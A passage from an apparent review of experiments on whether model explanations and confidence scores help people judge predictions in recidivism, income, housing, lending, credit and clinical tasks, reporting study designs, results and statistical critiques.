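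It is also hard to know whether familiarity caused the difference, because the two tasks differ in their features, their models and how strongly people feel about the subject. Participants also rated their own knowledge, and people who feel they understand crime are not necessarily good at predicting it.

Still, there is good reason to expect knowledge to matter, because a reader can question an attribution only with some idea of how the feature ought to affect the outcome. Most people have such ideas about prior arrests but not about what makes spruce grow. Liu and colleagues saw this in a think-aloud pilot study with 15 people. One participant considered drug offences minor, so they rejected a prediction in which a drug charge raised the risk. Another couldn't see why a violent charge should lower the predicted risk. Liu and colleagues suggest that people facing serious charges may behave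 more carefully because they have more to lose. Participants found this explanation hard to think of themselves, so their beliefs helped them check the model, but not reliably.

Alufaisan and colleagues suspect that the kind of data also matters, because in earlier experiments explanations improved decisions about photographs of food and about fake hotel reviews, but not decisions based on rows of features. The difficulty of the answer format probably isn't the reason, since their own participants had an easy yes-or-no choice and still gained no significant benefit from the rules. Differences between people could also contribute. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) examine them as one possible reason why even explanations designed to resemble the ones people give each other have had inconsistent effects.

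### Defendants unlike the training data

In most of these experiments, researchers randomly split one dataset into cases for training the model and cases for testing people. This favours the model, because the test cases resemble its training cases. In practice, a model may be used on people unlike any in its training data, and an attentive human reviewer might then contribute more.

Liu and colleagues created this situation by training models only on older defendants and testing them on both older and younger ones. The table shows how accurate the models and unaided participants were.

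| Defendants | Unaided people | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrial data, 25 or older | 60.9% | 68.4% |
| Pretrial data, under 25 | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| COMPAS, 26 or older | 60.0% | 65.5% |
| COMPAS, under 26 | 54.5% | 56.1% |

For each dataset, 1,296 people judged ten older and ten younger defendants. Some had no help. Others saw the model's prediction and all seven features, coloured to show the direction in which each feature moved the prediction. In an interactive version, participants could change a defendant's age or record and see whether the prediction changed. Some groups had explanations only during practice. No group saw the prediction by itself, so the experiment tests only the prediction and explanations together.

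The combined assistance did not significantly change accuracy in either dataset, for older or younger defendants. Similar assistance did improve accuracy in a third task, guessing a person's profession from a short biography. On biographies that resembled its training data, the model was right 84% of the time and unaided people only 63.5%, so people gained much more by following the model than in the recidivism tasks.

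The accuracy formula given earlier explains why following a recidivism model more often has so little effect on accuracy. If help makes people follow right and wrong predictions more often by the same amount, δ, their accuracy changes by only (2*p* − 1)δ, where *p* is the model's own accuracy. Following the model ten percentage points more often would raise accuracy by about 3.7 points for the older pretrial defendants and one point for the younger ones. Participants did respond to the predictions, since people who saw them for younger pretrial defendants agreed with the wrong ones significantly more often than people who had no help.

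People agreed with the models about ten percentage points less often on younger defendants than on older ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that participants recognised that the predictions were less reliable for younger defendants. But the drop also occurred among participants who saw no predictions, and they can't have been judging the models' reliability. It seems more likely that people's own judgements of young defendants simply differ from the models' predictions.

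The median session lasted 12 minutes with the interactive version and seven minutes in the non-interactive conditions. Participants rated the interactive help as more useful in both recidivism tasks, but they were no more accurate and no less likely to accept wrong predictions.

### Race

In Green and Chen's first experiment, 554 participants saw a model's risk scores without explanations. A high score raised their own estimates 25.9% more when the defendant was Black than when the defendant was white. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to go above the model's estimate for a Black defendant than for a white one.

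The second experiment had similar results. Green and Chen measured how far participants moved from the average unaided estimate towards the model's, much like the weight of advice. When the model's estimate was higher and participants saw only that estimate, they moved half of the way for Black defendants (0.50) and only about an eighth of the way for white ones (0.12).

Explanations did not clearly remove this disparity. Among participants who saw them, the difference in how far people moved their estimates was in the same direction but not significant, possibly because the data were too noisy to detect it. On a second measure, how far people's final estimates were above or below the model's, the difference between Black and white defendants remained significant. This difference was smallest when participants gave their own estimate first, at 0.6 percentage points, compared with 2.3 when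 they saw the model's estimate alone.

The explanation had little chance of correcting any racial bias in participants' predictions. It listed the features the model had used, and Green and Chen had left race out of the model, as developers of such tools usually do. They included race in the profiles because judges see it, so participants could still factor in their own views of race.

Liu and colleagues included race in their models to study how people used it, and they warn against including it in a real system. On COMPAS, participants who used the interactive explanations were more likely to name race and sex among the features that most influenced their own decisions. Liu and colleagues worry that the interface reinforced people's biases. Race was also one of the three features most strongly correlated with reoffending in that data, so some participants may have learned to use it by watching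 the model. An explanation that faithfully shows a model using race could therefore lead readers to use it too.

### What the results say about judges

Both teams caution that online workers aren't judges. A judge has seen many defendants, can read the file and hears from both lawyers, so may know things that would expose a mistake in the model. The lay experiments can't measure how much that knowledge helps. Researchers have since tested counterfactual explanations with sitting US judges, and compared SHAP with counterfactuals by showing pretrial data to lay participants.

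Other limits come from the task itself and would affect judges too. Whether someone misses a court date depends partly on events that nobody can foresee, even with an explanation of the score. The datasets also include outcomes only for defendants who were released, so researchers can't use them to score decisions about people who stayed in jail, though judges must make those decisions too.

A judge must also decide whether a defendant's risk justifies jail. Two judges who agree that a defendant has a 30% risk of violating the conditions of release may still disagree about this. Online participants earned a bonus for accurate estimates and did not have to make that decision.

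Courts nevertheless rely on the skill that these experiments tested. Green and Chen cite *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the use of COMPAS if the score came with a notice about its limitations, and stressed that courts should use their own discretion with each defendant. That safeguard works only if judges can tell when a score deserves less weight. Laypeople in the experiments could not do this reliably, whether or not they were shown reasons for the score.

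Judges may also ignore the score. After Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment, the tool recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants. Green and Chen report that the share actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, before falling towards its earlier level. Explanations might change how seriously judges take such a tool, but an experiment that pays people for accurate estimates is poorly suited to testing this.

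## Attributions compared with confidence scores in income prediction

Participants in the recidivism experiments could seldom tell which predictions deserved less weight. A confidence score shows this directly, since 55% means the model is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Attributions might show it indirectly, because a panel in which no feature pushes strongly towards either answer should make the reader cautious. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested both displays on the Adult income data.

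### Why an uncertain prediction may not look uncertain

Suppose the average person has a 25% chance of a high income, and a model predicts a 55% chance for each of two people. The figures in the table are in percentage points.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 25 | 25 |
| Marital status | +35 | +9 |
| Occupation | +15 | +8 |
| Years of education | −12 | +7 |
| Age | −8 | +6 |
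| Predicted chance of a high income | 55 | 55 |

Both cases have a confidence score of 55%, but the first panel has one long bar with an obvious rationale, while the second has four short bars that all point the same way. Neither panel makes the prediction look close to 50/50. A reader could recover the probability by adding the bars to the baseline, but few will do that for every case.

Short bars can also accompany a fairly confident prediction. If all four attributions were zero, the predicted chance would be 25%, so the model would predict a low income with 75% confidence. Short bars mean that the prediction is close to the baseline, which indicates uncertainty only if the baseline is near 50%.

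### Confidence scores and the choice to follow the model

Zhang and colleagues' first experiment had 72 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The researchers wanted participants to be about as skilled as the model, because if the model were far better, anything that made people follow it would look helpful. They therefore gave participants 20 practice cases with feedback and added a column of base rates to each profile. A 5 next to "executive and managerial", for instance, meant that 5 in 10 people with such jobs earned over $50,000. Participants received three dollars, plus five cents for each correct final answer and minus two cents for each wrong one.

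Each participant judged 40 people, eight from each of five bands of model confidence between 50% and 100%. For each person, participants gave their own answer, saw the model's information and then chose between their answer and the model's. Because uncertain cases were overrepresented, the model was right on 75% of the cases shown, compared with 84% of randomly chosen cases. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own.

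The experiment had eight conditions with nine people in each. Half the participants saw confidence scores, in the form "correct 8 times out of 10". Half saw the model's prediction, while the others had to decide whether to hand the case over to the model without seeing its prediction. Half worked with a model that lacked the most important feature, marital status, and knew it was missing.

The main measure was how often participants switched to the model's answer when it differed from their own, or let the model decide without seeing its prediction. Participants shown confidence scores did so more often overall (F(1, 64) = 4.64, p = 0.035). The increase came mostly from predictions with over 80% confidence, and below 60% they seemed to switch slightly less than participants without scores. The effect of showing scores clearly depended on the confidence level (F(4, 256) = 15.8, p < 0.001),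 and the pattern was similar for participants who never saw the prediction. Without scores, switching did not vary significantly with the model's confidence (p = 0.126), so participants apparently had little sense of when the model was unsure.

The scores thus made people follow the model more selectively, but their final answers were not significantly more accurate.

### SHAP bars in place of a score

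In the second experiment, nine new participants saw the prediction along with its SHAP values, drawn as orange and blue bars, including one for the baseline. Zhang and colleagues compared them with 18 people from the first experiment, nine who had seen only the prediction and nine who had also seen the confidence score. People alone were right 63% of the time, and the model was again right 75% of the time.

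| Difference among the three displays | Test result |
|---|---|
| Switching to the model | F(2, 24) = 4.17, p = 0.028 |
| How switching varied with the model's confidence | F(8, 96) = 3.81, p < 0.001 |
| Agreement with the model | F(2, 24) = 0.64, p = 0.54 |
| Final accuracy | F(2, 24) = 0.81, p = 0.46 |

The differences in switching came from the confidence scores. People who saw SHAP bars switched about as often as people who saw only the prediction (p = 0.66), and their switching rate was similar whether or not the model was confident. Their final accuracy was, if anything, slightly lower.

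Zhang and colleagues also report follow-up tests in which confidence scores led to more switching than the prediction alone (p = 0.011) and the SHAP bars (p < 0.001). These p-values are too small to be consistent with the overall result, because with 27 people and an F of 4.17, the largest difference between two groups could have a p-value no lower than about 0.02. The follow-up tests may have treated each person's results in the five confidence bands as if they came from five different people. The overall difference in switching doesn't depend on these tests.

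Groups of nine are too small to rule out a useful gain in accuracy. Over 40 such cases, luck alone would shift one person's accuracy by about six or seven percentage points. Even if everyone were equally skilled, a difference between two groups of nine would have to be about nine points to be reliably detectable. In the first experiment, which compared 36 people who saw confidence scores with 36 who didn't, the equivalent figure is about four points. The nine people who saw SHAP bars were also recruited later, so they were not randomly assigned to that display.

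The SHAP bars may have added less because every participant could already see from the base rates which features went with high incomes. Attributions might be more useful to someone who isn't shown the base rates.

Still, the lack of selectivity fits how the panels looked. In two low-confidence examples that Zhang and colleagues print, marital status was the main reason for predicting a high income. Most readers would find that sensible and would see the same reason on many confident predictions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people checked whether the top features made sense but did not add up the bars. Some may have ignored the panel.

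### Why more selective trust didn't improve decisions

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that people and the model tended to err on the same cases. Cases where the model had low confidence were also hard for people, so those who rejected its prediction had no better answer of their own. On high-confidence cases, people and the model usually agreed already, so people had few chances to switch to the model's prediction.

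A little algebra shows how much this limits the benefit. Let *m* be the model's accuracy on some group of yes-or-no cases, *h* the person's, and *b* the share that both get right. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The model alone is right on *m* − *b* of the cases and the person alone on *h* − *b*. If the person switches in an extra share δ of disagreements, regardless of who is right, accuracy changes by

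$$\delta\,[(m-b)-(h-b)] = \delta\,(m-h).$$

In this experiment, the model was more accurate than people in every confidence band. On average, participants would have done best by always switching to the model's prediction, so caution about low-confidence predictions could only reduce their accuracy unless they could tell when they were right and the model was wrong.

The possible gains on confident predictions were small too. If people were 12 points less accurate than the model on cases above 80% confidence, and scores made them switch 25 points more often, they would gain three points on those cases and 1.2 points across all 40 cases. Neither experiment could have detected a gain that small. In an earlier experiment on detecting deception, which Zhang and colleagues discuss, the model was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so the same increase in switching would have added nine points.

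Confidence scores should help more when people are more accurate than the model on cases that are hard for the model. Zhang and colleagues tried to give participants this advantage by showing them marital status and withholding it from the model, but the model's accuracy on random cases fell only from 84% to 83%, so the extra information was of little use. Fraud analysts' outside knowledge may be more useful.

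### Later experiments with confidence and attributions

The finding about attributions has mostly held up. Weerts et al. and Oliveira e Silva et al. likewise found no clear gain in accuracy from SHAP values in their experiments.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications. One group had no help, and another saw the model's prediction, confidence and overall accuracy. Four more groups saw the same information plus an explanation, and for one of these groups the explanation was a chart of SHAP values. High confidence more than tripled the odds that people agreed with the model. The SHAP group's gain in accuracy (an odds ratio of about 1.4, p = 0.035) did not meet the significance threshold of 0.01 that Cau and Spano had set because they were running several tests,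 though a modest benefit is possible. The explanations did not significantly change how people responded to the confidence score.

People followed that score even though it was a poor guide on these loans. Cau and Spano chose the cases so that the model was right on two of the four high-confidence loans and three of the four low-confidence ones. The scores also came from a measure of the model's uncertainty and ran as low as 9%, although a model choosing between two answers should give the one it picks a probability of at least 50%.

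It is less clear than it seemed in 2020 whether confidence scores can improve accuracy. Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, tested 445 people on the income data, German credit applications and pupils' grades. Some of these researchers had earlier found no significant gain from anchor rules on the income task. Participants saw no prediction, a prediction, or a prediction with a visual display of its probability. Adding the display to the prediction raised accuracy further (p = 0.049), by about a quarter of the gain from the prediction alone. With the display, people's confidence also matched their accuracy better.

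This is the strongest evidence against Zhang and colleagues' null result on accuracy, although the p-value is only just below 0.05. Marusich and colleagues attribute the gain to high-quality probabilities, which they checked against the true outcomes using the Brier score, the squared gap between a probability and the outcome. The score was low when the model was right and high when it was wrong, but this is weak evidence of quality because it is true almost by definition. Any probability on the correct side of 50% has a Brier score below 0.25. A second experiment with 600 people found no significant difference between four ways of displaying the probabilities visually.

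Few participants did better than the model. In the first experiment, 2 of 150 did so with the prediction alone and 7 of 148 with the probability display. Marusich and colleagues give much the same explanation as Zhang and colleagues, which is that the participants and the model had the same information.

### When the confidence score is wrong

Zhang and colleagues had checked that their model's scores were well calibrated, meaning that predictions with 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time, but many models' scores are not well calibrated. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to recognise cities from photographs with help from a model that was right 70% of the time. Its scores averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Its help raised accuracy by 11.9 points when the scores were right on average,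 7.2 points when they were too high and 6.5 points when they were too low. People followed too many wrong suggestions from the overconfident model and rejected too many right ones from the underconfident model. Only 26% to 29% noticed the problem.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants about the miscalibration and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters then recognised the miscalibration, but they also lost trust in the predictions and rejected correct ones more often, so their results did not improve.

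Small calibration errors may matter less. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025), 175 people played loan officers, 35 in each of five groups. Calibration cut the average gap between the model's stated probabilities and the actual frequencies from about six percentage points to under one, but it did not change people's trust or how closely their decisions followed the predictions. Decisions followed the predictions more closely when Nizri and colleagues adjusted the calibrated probabilities for the way people misjudge probabilities, for instance by displaying 90% for a real chance of 80%. But that display is deliberately inaccurate, and the main measures did not include whether people made better loan decisions.

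Even a confidence score that matches a model's accuracy can make people worse at judging their own. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) describes an experiment in which 270 people predicted incomes alone, then with a model, then alone again. They were right about 64% of the time without help, while the model was right 80% of the time and displayed 80% confidence on average. People's confidence in their own answers moved towards the model's. Most were already overconfident, so this widened the gap between their confidence and their accuracy. Feedback after each case weakened the effect. No group did the middle stage without the model, so practice may account for some of the change.

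### Attributions that show their own uncertainty

Another approach is to show the uncertainty in each attribution by giving it as a range. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) tests such ranges by retraining the model on resampled data and checking how much the attributions vary. It also compares the ranges for confident and ambiguous predictions. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) separates uncertainty due to noisy outcomes from uncertainty due to a lack of similar training cases. High uncertainty of the second kind is a warning that the explanation has little support. Both evaluations are computational, so they don't establish whether reviewers would notice the warnings or use them well.

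An older method, from *Getting a CLUE* (2020), explains uncertainty directly by showing how a case would have to change for the model to become more certain. In the paper's user study, participants used examples from COMPAS and a law-school dataset to judge whether the model would be certain about a new case. They did better with this method than with the alternatives, mainly because they recognised more of the certain cases. But they were again judging the model, and did not have to predict who would reoffend.

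In *Show or Suppress?*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021) tested uncertain attributions in a decision task. Their 131 participants accepted or rejected wines using five chemical measurements, two of them imprecise, and a model's quality score. Each person judged 15 wines with each of two displays. One display had ordinary attributions, and another added a ± figure to each attribution showing how far the measurement error could shift it. The ± figures increased the time per wine from 15.3 to 18.3 seconds without significantly improving decisions or trust.

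In interviews with 12 other people, Wang and colleagues saw one way such ranges can backfire. One interviewee thought that a low level of vinegar taint should raise a wine's score, but the attribution was −0.1. Because its uncertainty was ±1.0, she decided that the true value could be positive, so she kept her view and raised her estimate by a full point.

A third display shifted some of the attribution from the imprecise measurements to the others. People trusted the model more with it than with ordinary attributions. Wang and colleagues also report about 1.3 more correct decisions out of 15, although their summary table lists the difference as not significant. Every prediction in the experiment fell on the correct side of the cut-off, so people had no wrong predictions to catch and greater trust could only help their decisions.

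## House prices and loans: how attributions change estimates and beliefs

Participants in the wine experiment could only accept or reject each bottle, so a small shift in their opinion often didn't change their decisions. When people estimate a price, researchers can measure how far each person moves towards the model's prediction. They can also show everyone the same house that the model has badly overpriced and measure how much of that error ends up in people's estimates.

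The simplest measure is the deviation, the distance between a person's final estimate and the model's prediction. As with agreement, we can't tell from it whether the model influenced anyone. Suppose the model predicts $1.2 million and two people settle on $1.15 million, a deviation of $50,000 each. If one started at $1.15 million and the other at $800,000, their weights of advice are 0 and 0.875.

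### Apartment prices and a model's visible weights

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used both measures in four experiments with 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and others didn't. These weights were not SHAP or LIME attributions. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded predictions for all but one of the test apartments.

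In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. For each one, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction and gave their own estimate. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing their model's predictions (p < 0.001). But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model (p = 0.5). The experiment was large enough to detect a $50,000 difference in deviation fairly reliably. Following the model more closely would have helped, because its average error on ordinary apartments was smaller than theirs.

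The last two apartments tested whether people would catch a large mistake. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who saw the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who didn't (p = 0.003). The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People with a model priced it less accurately than people without one, and seeing the weights made their estimates even worse. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, had similar results.

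The third experiment had 1,000 participants, who estimated all twelve prices before they heard about the model. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the simple model with visible weights and the larger one with hidden weights (p = 0.2). This time, people who saw the weights were no worse than people who did not at correcting the price of either unusual apartment. Making an estimate first may have led them to look properly at the apartment. Another possible explanation is that participants could no longer see their guess of the model's prediction while giving their own estimate. In the first two experiments, an accurate guess of an inflated price may have pulled that estimate up.

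Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore dropped the guessing step in the fourth experiment, with 800 people. Those who saw the weights again stayed closer to the model's inflated prices for two unusual apartments (p < 0.001 for both), so the guesses can't fully explain this. Half the participants also got a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among them, seeing the weights made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that the weights probably overloaded people with information and distracted them from the odd layout. That fits the results, but a warning that names the problem would probably also help people who had missed it for some other reason.

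A SHAP chart might have a different effect. If the average apartment had 1.5 bathrooms, the chart for the three-bathroom apartment would show a $525,000 bar for bathrooms. That long bar might draw participants' attention to the feature they overlooked. It might also reassure them that there was a reason for the high price.

In a pilot for the third experiment, participants gave a first estimate for each apartment, saw the model's prediction and then revised their estimate. Unexpectedly, people who saw the two weights gave first estimates that were closer to the predictions they hadn't yet seen (p < 0.001). They had apparently learned the model's prices per bathroom and per square foot and begun using them.

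### A lending game in three stages

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, studied this kind of learning with LIME and SHAP. In their first study, 607 laypeople played investors with 10 units of money, which they could keep or lend to a borrower. An investor who lent the money ended up with 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing if the borrower kept it, so lending paid off on average if the chance of repayment was above 50%. The borrowers were real people who had made their choices in an earlier study. Investors saw ten facts about each borrower, including personality scores, patience, competitiveness and whether the person had siblings.

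The game had three stages, none with feedback on the outcomes:

1. Investors judged ten borrowers without help.
2. They judged 20 new borrowers with a model's prediction. About half of the investors also saw LIME attributions, which Bauer and colleagues drew as red and green bars without numbers.
3. They judged the ten borrowers from the first stage again, without help and without being told that these were the same people.

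Bauer and colleagues estimated how much each trait affected the decision to lend, how this changed between stages, and how the change differed between investors with and without LIME.

While the bars were on the screen, investors gave more weight to competitiveness (up 240%) and patience (up 95%), the two traits that LIME marked as most important. They gave 45% less weight to agreeableness, which they had relied on most at the start but which hardly affected the model's predictions. They also gave 27% less weight to the prediction itself.

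After the help ended, investors kept part of the extra weight they had put on competitiveness and patience, which stayed 149% and 59% above the starting level. The weight on agreeableness returned to roughly its starting level. Investors thus kept only the lessons that agreed with their earlier views. Those who had seen only predictions showed no significant lasting change in how they weighed the traits.

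### Why the investors did worse with LIME

| Stage | Accuracy, prediction only | Accuracy, with LIME | Repaying borrowers funded, prediction only | Repaying borrowers funded, with LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no help) | 60.3% | 60.7% | 64.9% | 67.4% |
| 2 (with help) | 63.1% | 57.5% | 64.6% | 57.5% |
| 3 (no help) | 62.7% | 56.5% | 65.1% | 60.2% |

The LIME group was significantly less accurate in the second and third stages. About 78% of borrowers repaid, which means that both groups turned down roughly 58% of the non-repaying borrowers in the second stage. The LIME group rejected more good borrowers without rejecting more bad ones, so its discrimination between them was worse. (Lending to everyone would have been right about 78% of the time, more often than either group or the model, which was right about 70% of the time.)

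Most of the harm came from decisions about very competitive borrowers. When the model predicted that such a borrower would repay, investors with LIME overruled it 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for investors who saw only the prediction. Both groups guessed that the model was right about 71% of the time, so investors with LIME didn't think it was less accurate.

The investors seem to have counted competitiveness twice. A red bar means the trait has already lowered the predicted chance of repayment. If competitiveness lowers that chance from 75% to 65%, the model still predicts repayment. An investor who then refuses the loan because of the red bar is counting the same evidence against the borrower again.

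Investors were also unlucky with the borrowers. Very competitive borrowers repaid about as often as the others (77% against 80%), but the game used only 50 borrowers, of whom 19 were very competitive. The model had learned from 1,054 other people, among whom competitiveness may well have predicted repayment better. With different borrowers, investors might have lost less by focusing on competitiveness.

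### Property professionals and their prior beliefs

In the second study, 153 people from the German property industry, with almost 14 years' experience on average, estimated listing prices per square metre. The apartments differed only in their city (Frankfurt or Cologne), whether they had a balcony, and the share of Green Party voters in the district. Participants first used sliders to state how many euros each feature added or subtracted. They then priced eight apartments with no help, with a model's prediction, or with the prediction and its SHAP values in euros. Afterwards they set the sliders again.

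The slider settings changed by an average of €166 without help, €165 with the prediction and €299 with SHAP. To find out whether people moved towards the SHAP values, Bauer and colleagues treated each later belief as a mixture:

$$\text{later belief} = a \times \text{earlier belief} + (1-a) \times \text{SHAP value}.$$

An *a* of 1 would mean the person had learned nothing from the attribution. The SHAP group gave the displayed values about 25 percentage points more weight than the other groups did. So even experienced professionals treated a model's attributions as information about the housing market.

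People changed their beliefs less in response to a SHAP value that contradicted them. When the SHAP value had the opposite sign from a person's earlier belief, each additional €100 in the SHAP value was associated with a change of about €30 in the later belief, compared with about €47 when the signs matched. When people had been confident in their earlier belief, the change was about €15 for opposite signs and €45 for matching signs. When they had been less confident, the two figures did not differ significantly.

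Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias because an ideal reasoner would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it fit their beliefs. That standard seems too strict if people are unsure how good the model is. A real estate agent who knows that balconies raise prices has reason to trust a model less if it lowers its estimate because of one. But discounting explanations in this way also protects wrong beliefs, so attributions are least likely to correct the reviewers who most need correction.

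Finally, participants priced an apartment in Chemnitz, a smaller eastern city with a very different housing market, without any help.

| Average estimate (euros per square metre) | Few Green voters | Many Green voters |
|---|---|---|
| No help earlier | 4,752 | 5,231 |
| Prediction earlier | 5,141 | 4,600 |
| Prediction and SHAP earlier | 3,140 | 6,092 |

People who had seen SHAP values applied what they had learned about Green voters in Frankfurt and Cologne to a city that was not in the model's data. The gap between their two average estimates is nearly €3,000, more than twice the difference of about €1,265 between the SHAP values they had seen. The size of this effect is very uncertain, because each average comes from at most about 25 people and the result for many Green voters is significant only at the 0.10 level. The professionals' beliefs changed, but Bauer and colleagues found no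 significant difference in the accuracy of their price estimates.

People's beliefs about their own ability also matter when they can delegate a case to a model, because they need to know when the model would do better. *Knowing (Not) to Know* (von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues, 2025), a sequel by largely the same group, reports two experiments with domain experts, who were paid according to their results. The experiments examined whether explanations affect people's confidence in their own ability and, through it, their decision to delegate a task to AI. The lending game suggests one way explanations could discourage people from delegating when they should, because an investor who has just seen a red bar that supports a mistaken belief has little reason to hand over the decision.

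### Explanations and agreement in loan decisions

LIME attributions led the investors to overrule the model more often. In other lending experiments, explanations left agreement with the model about the same or raised it.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* describes a pilot with 121 laypeople who decided on 12 loan applications from a peer-to-peer lending site. The model's recommendation was right for eight of the applications. One group saw only the recommendation, and another also saw each feature's importance in the model. A third saw predicted outcomes, the money the lender could expect to gain or lose from each choice.

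Overreliance was 62.0% with the recommendation alone, 62.5% with feature importance and 70.9% with predicted outcomes. The differences were not significant (p = 0.14), and accuracy was between 65% and 67% in all three groups. People who saw predicted outcomes followed more of the wrong recommendations but also more of the right ones, and the two effects offset each other. The increase in agreement came mostly from cases where the display predicted a loss, perhaps because a loss in dollars is harder to ignore than a plain recommendation to refuse.

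The 62.5% figure is weak evidence about SHAP or LIME because the importance scores described the model as a whole. The scores were the same for every applicant, so they gave participants no new reason to accept or reject a particular recommendation.

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) had 350 lay participants predict whether people would repay small loans on time. The study used attributions for individual cases, calculated from the weights of a logistic regression that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. One version of the model used the applicant's gender, while the other used the applicant's university and lowered the score for attendance at a women's college. Both versions predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women.

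Attributions helped people notice the unfairness when the chart listed gender, but not when it listed universities. In both versions, people who saw attributions predicted on-time repayment for fewer women than people who saw only the model's prediction did, so recognising the bias was not enough to stop people from following it.

Some participants' comments suggest they learned the bias from the chart. Without attributions, people judged universities by their own ideas of prestige, but one participant who saw attributions wrote of an applicant from a women's college, "The applicant didn't go to a good college."

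Accuracy also rose with attributions, but the increase is hard to interpret. Goyal and colleagues added gender to real loan records in a way that linked it to repayment, and they estimated the correct answers partly from that link. An answer that followed the bias could therefore count as accurate.

Halfway through, participants learned that the model was biased, and some also learned which universities were women's colleges. After these warnings, people who saw attributions approved more women, but their decisions were not significantly fairer than those of people who had seen neither attributions nor warnings. The warnings seem mainly to have undone the harm the attributions had caused.

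All these lending experiments used laypeople, and Bauer and colleagues mention loan officers only as an illustration. A loan officer probably has firmer beliefs about income and credit history than a layperson has about a stranger's patience. If loan officers respond like the property professionals, they will accept attributions that fit those beliefs more readily than ones that challenge them.

### Applicants looking for mistakes in credit decisions

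An applicant refused credit also has to judge a model's output, to decide whether to challenge it. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, studied this choice for the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator. They asked 8,860 adults to imagine themselves as the applicant in five cases and to accept or challenge each decision. Three of the decisions were wrongful refusals.

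The comparison group saw an overview of all the data available to the algorithm, with the averages for past applicants. A second group saw only the features the algorithm had used, how important each was and whether it helped or hurt the application. This display is close to an attribution, though it used neither SHAP nor LIME. A third group saw a combination of the first two displays, and a fourth saw that combination plus the exact decision rule.

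| Share judging the decision correctly | Data overview | Features used | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Correct refusal | 94% | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| Refusal based on wrong data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Refusal based too heavily on one feature | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Refusal that ignored a relevant feature | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |

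Explaining the algorithm helped slightly when its data was wrong. It had counted a debt-collection account that the applicant didn't have, and people could find this error by comparing the explanation with the applicant's profile. To find the other two errors, people had to question the algorithm's reasoning, and the explanations made them less likely to do so. In one of these cases, the algorithm never considered income, so it refused someone who earned £280,000 a year.

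Part of this difference may come from the data overview. It listed the features the algorithm had ignored and gave averages for comparison, so an unusually high income would have stood out. The effect of the decision rule is easier to interpret, because the last two groups otherwise saw the same information. Adding the rule cut the share of people who spotted the algorithm's reliance on one feature from 71% to 59%. Belton and colleagues suggest that people checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule and didn't ask whether the rule made sense.

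People who saw more of the algorithm's reasoning caught fewer of its mistakes overall, but they felt more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision and were more likely to say that they had enough information. In the data overview group, 72% felt confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, compared with 76% to 78% in the other groups.

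## Clinicians using attributions with patient risk predictions

A doctor who doubts a prediction can examine the patient, whereas the credit applicants could check an algorithm only against what was on their screens. Doctors also know enough physiology to question an attribution that a layperson would have to accept. Researchers have tested whether explanations help anesthesiologists, psychiatrists and intensive-care clinicians, using predictions and advice based on records, laboratory values and vital signs.

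### What clinicians know and the model doesn't

In *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017) asked four anesthesiologists which factors they consider when judging the risk of hypoxemia, or low blood oxygen. For predictions made before surgery, lung disease came second in their combined ranking and asthma fourth. The model gave both little importance because neither was recorded well in the hospitals' data. An anesthesiologist who learns that a patient has asthma therefore has reason to raise the risk estimate, but the attribution chart wouldn't show that the model had missed the asthma.

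Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, watched 24 intensive-care clinicians decide how to treat patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Eleven of them said it would help to gather more information at the bedside, for instance with an ultrasound scan or by raising the patient's legs to test whether fluids would help. One said that a measurement or two like this would be more reliable than anything the algorithm had. The clinicians couldn't do this because the experiment used recorded data. Such experiments may therefore underestimate how often doctors would catch a model's mistakes on the ward.

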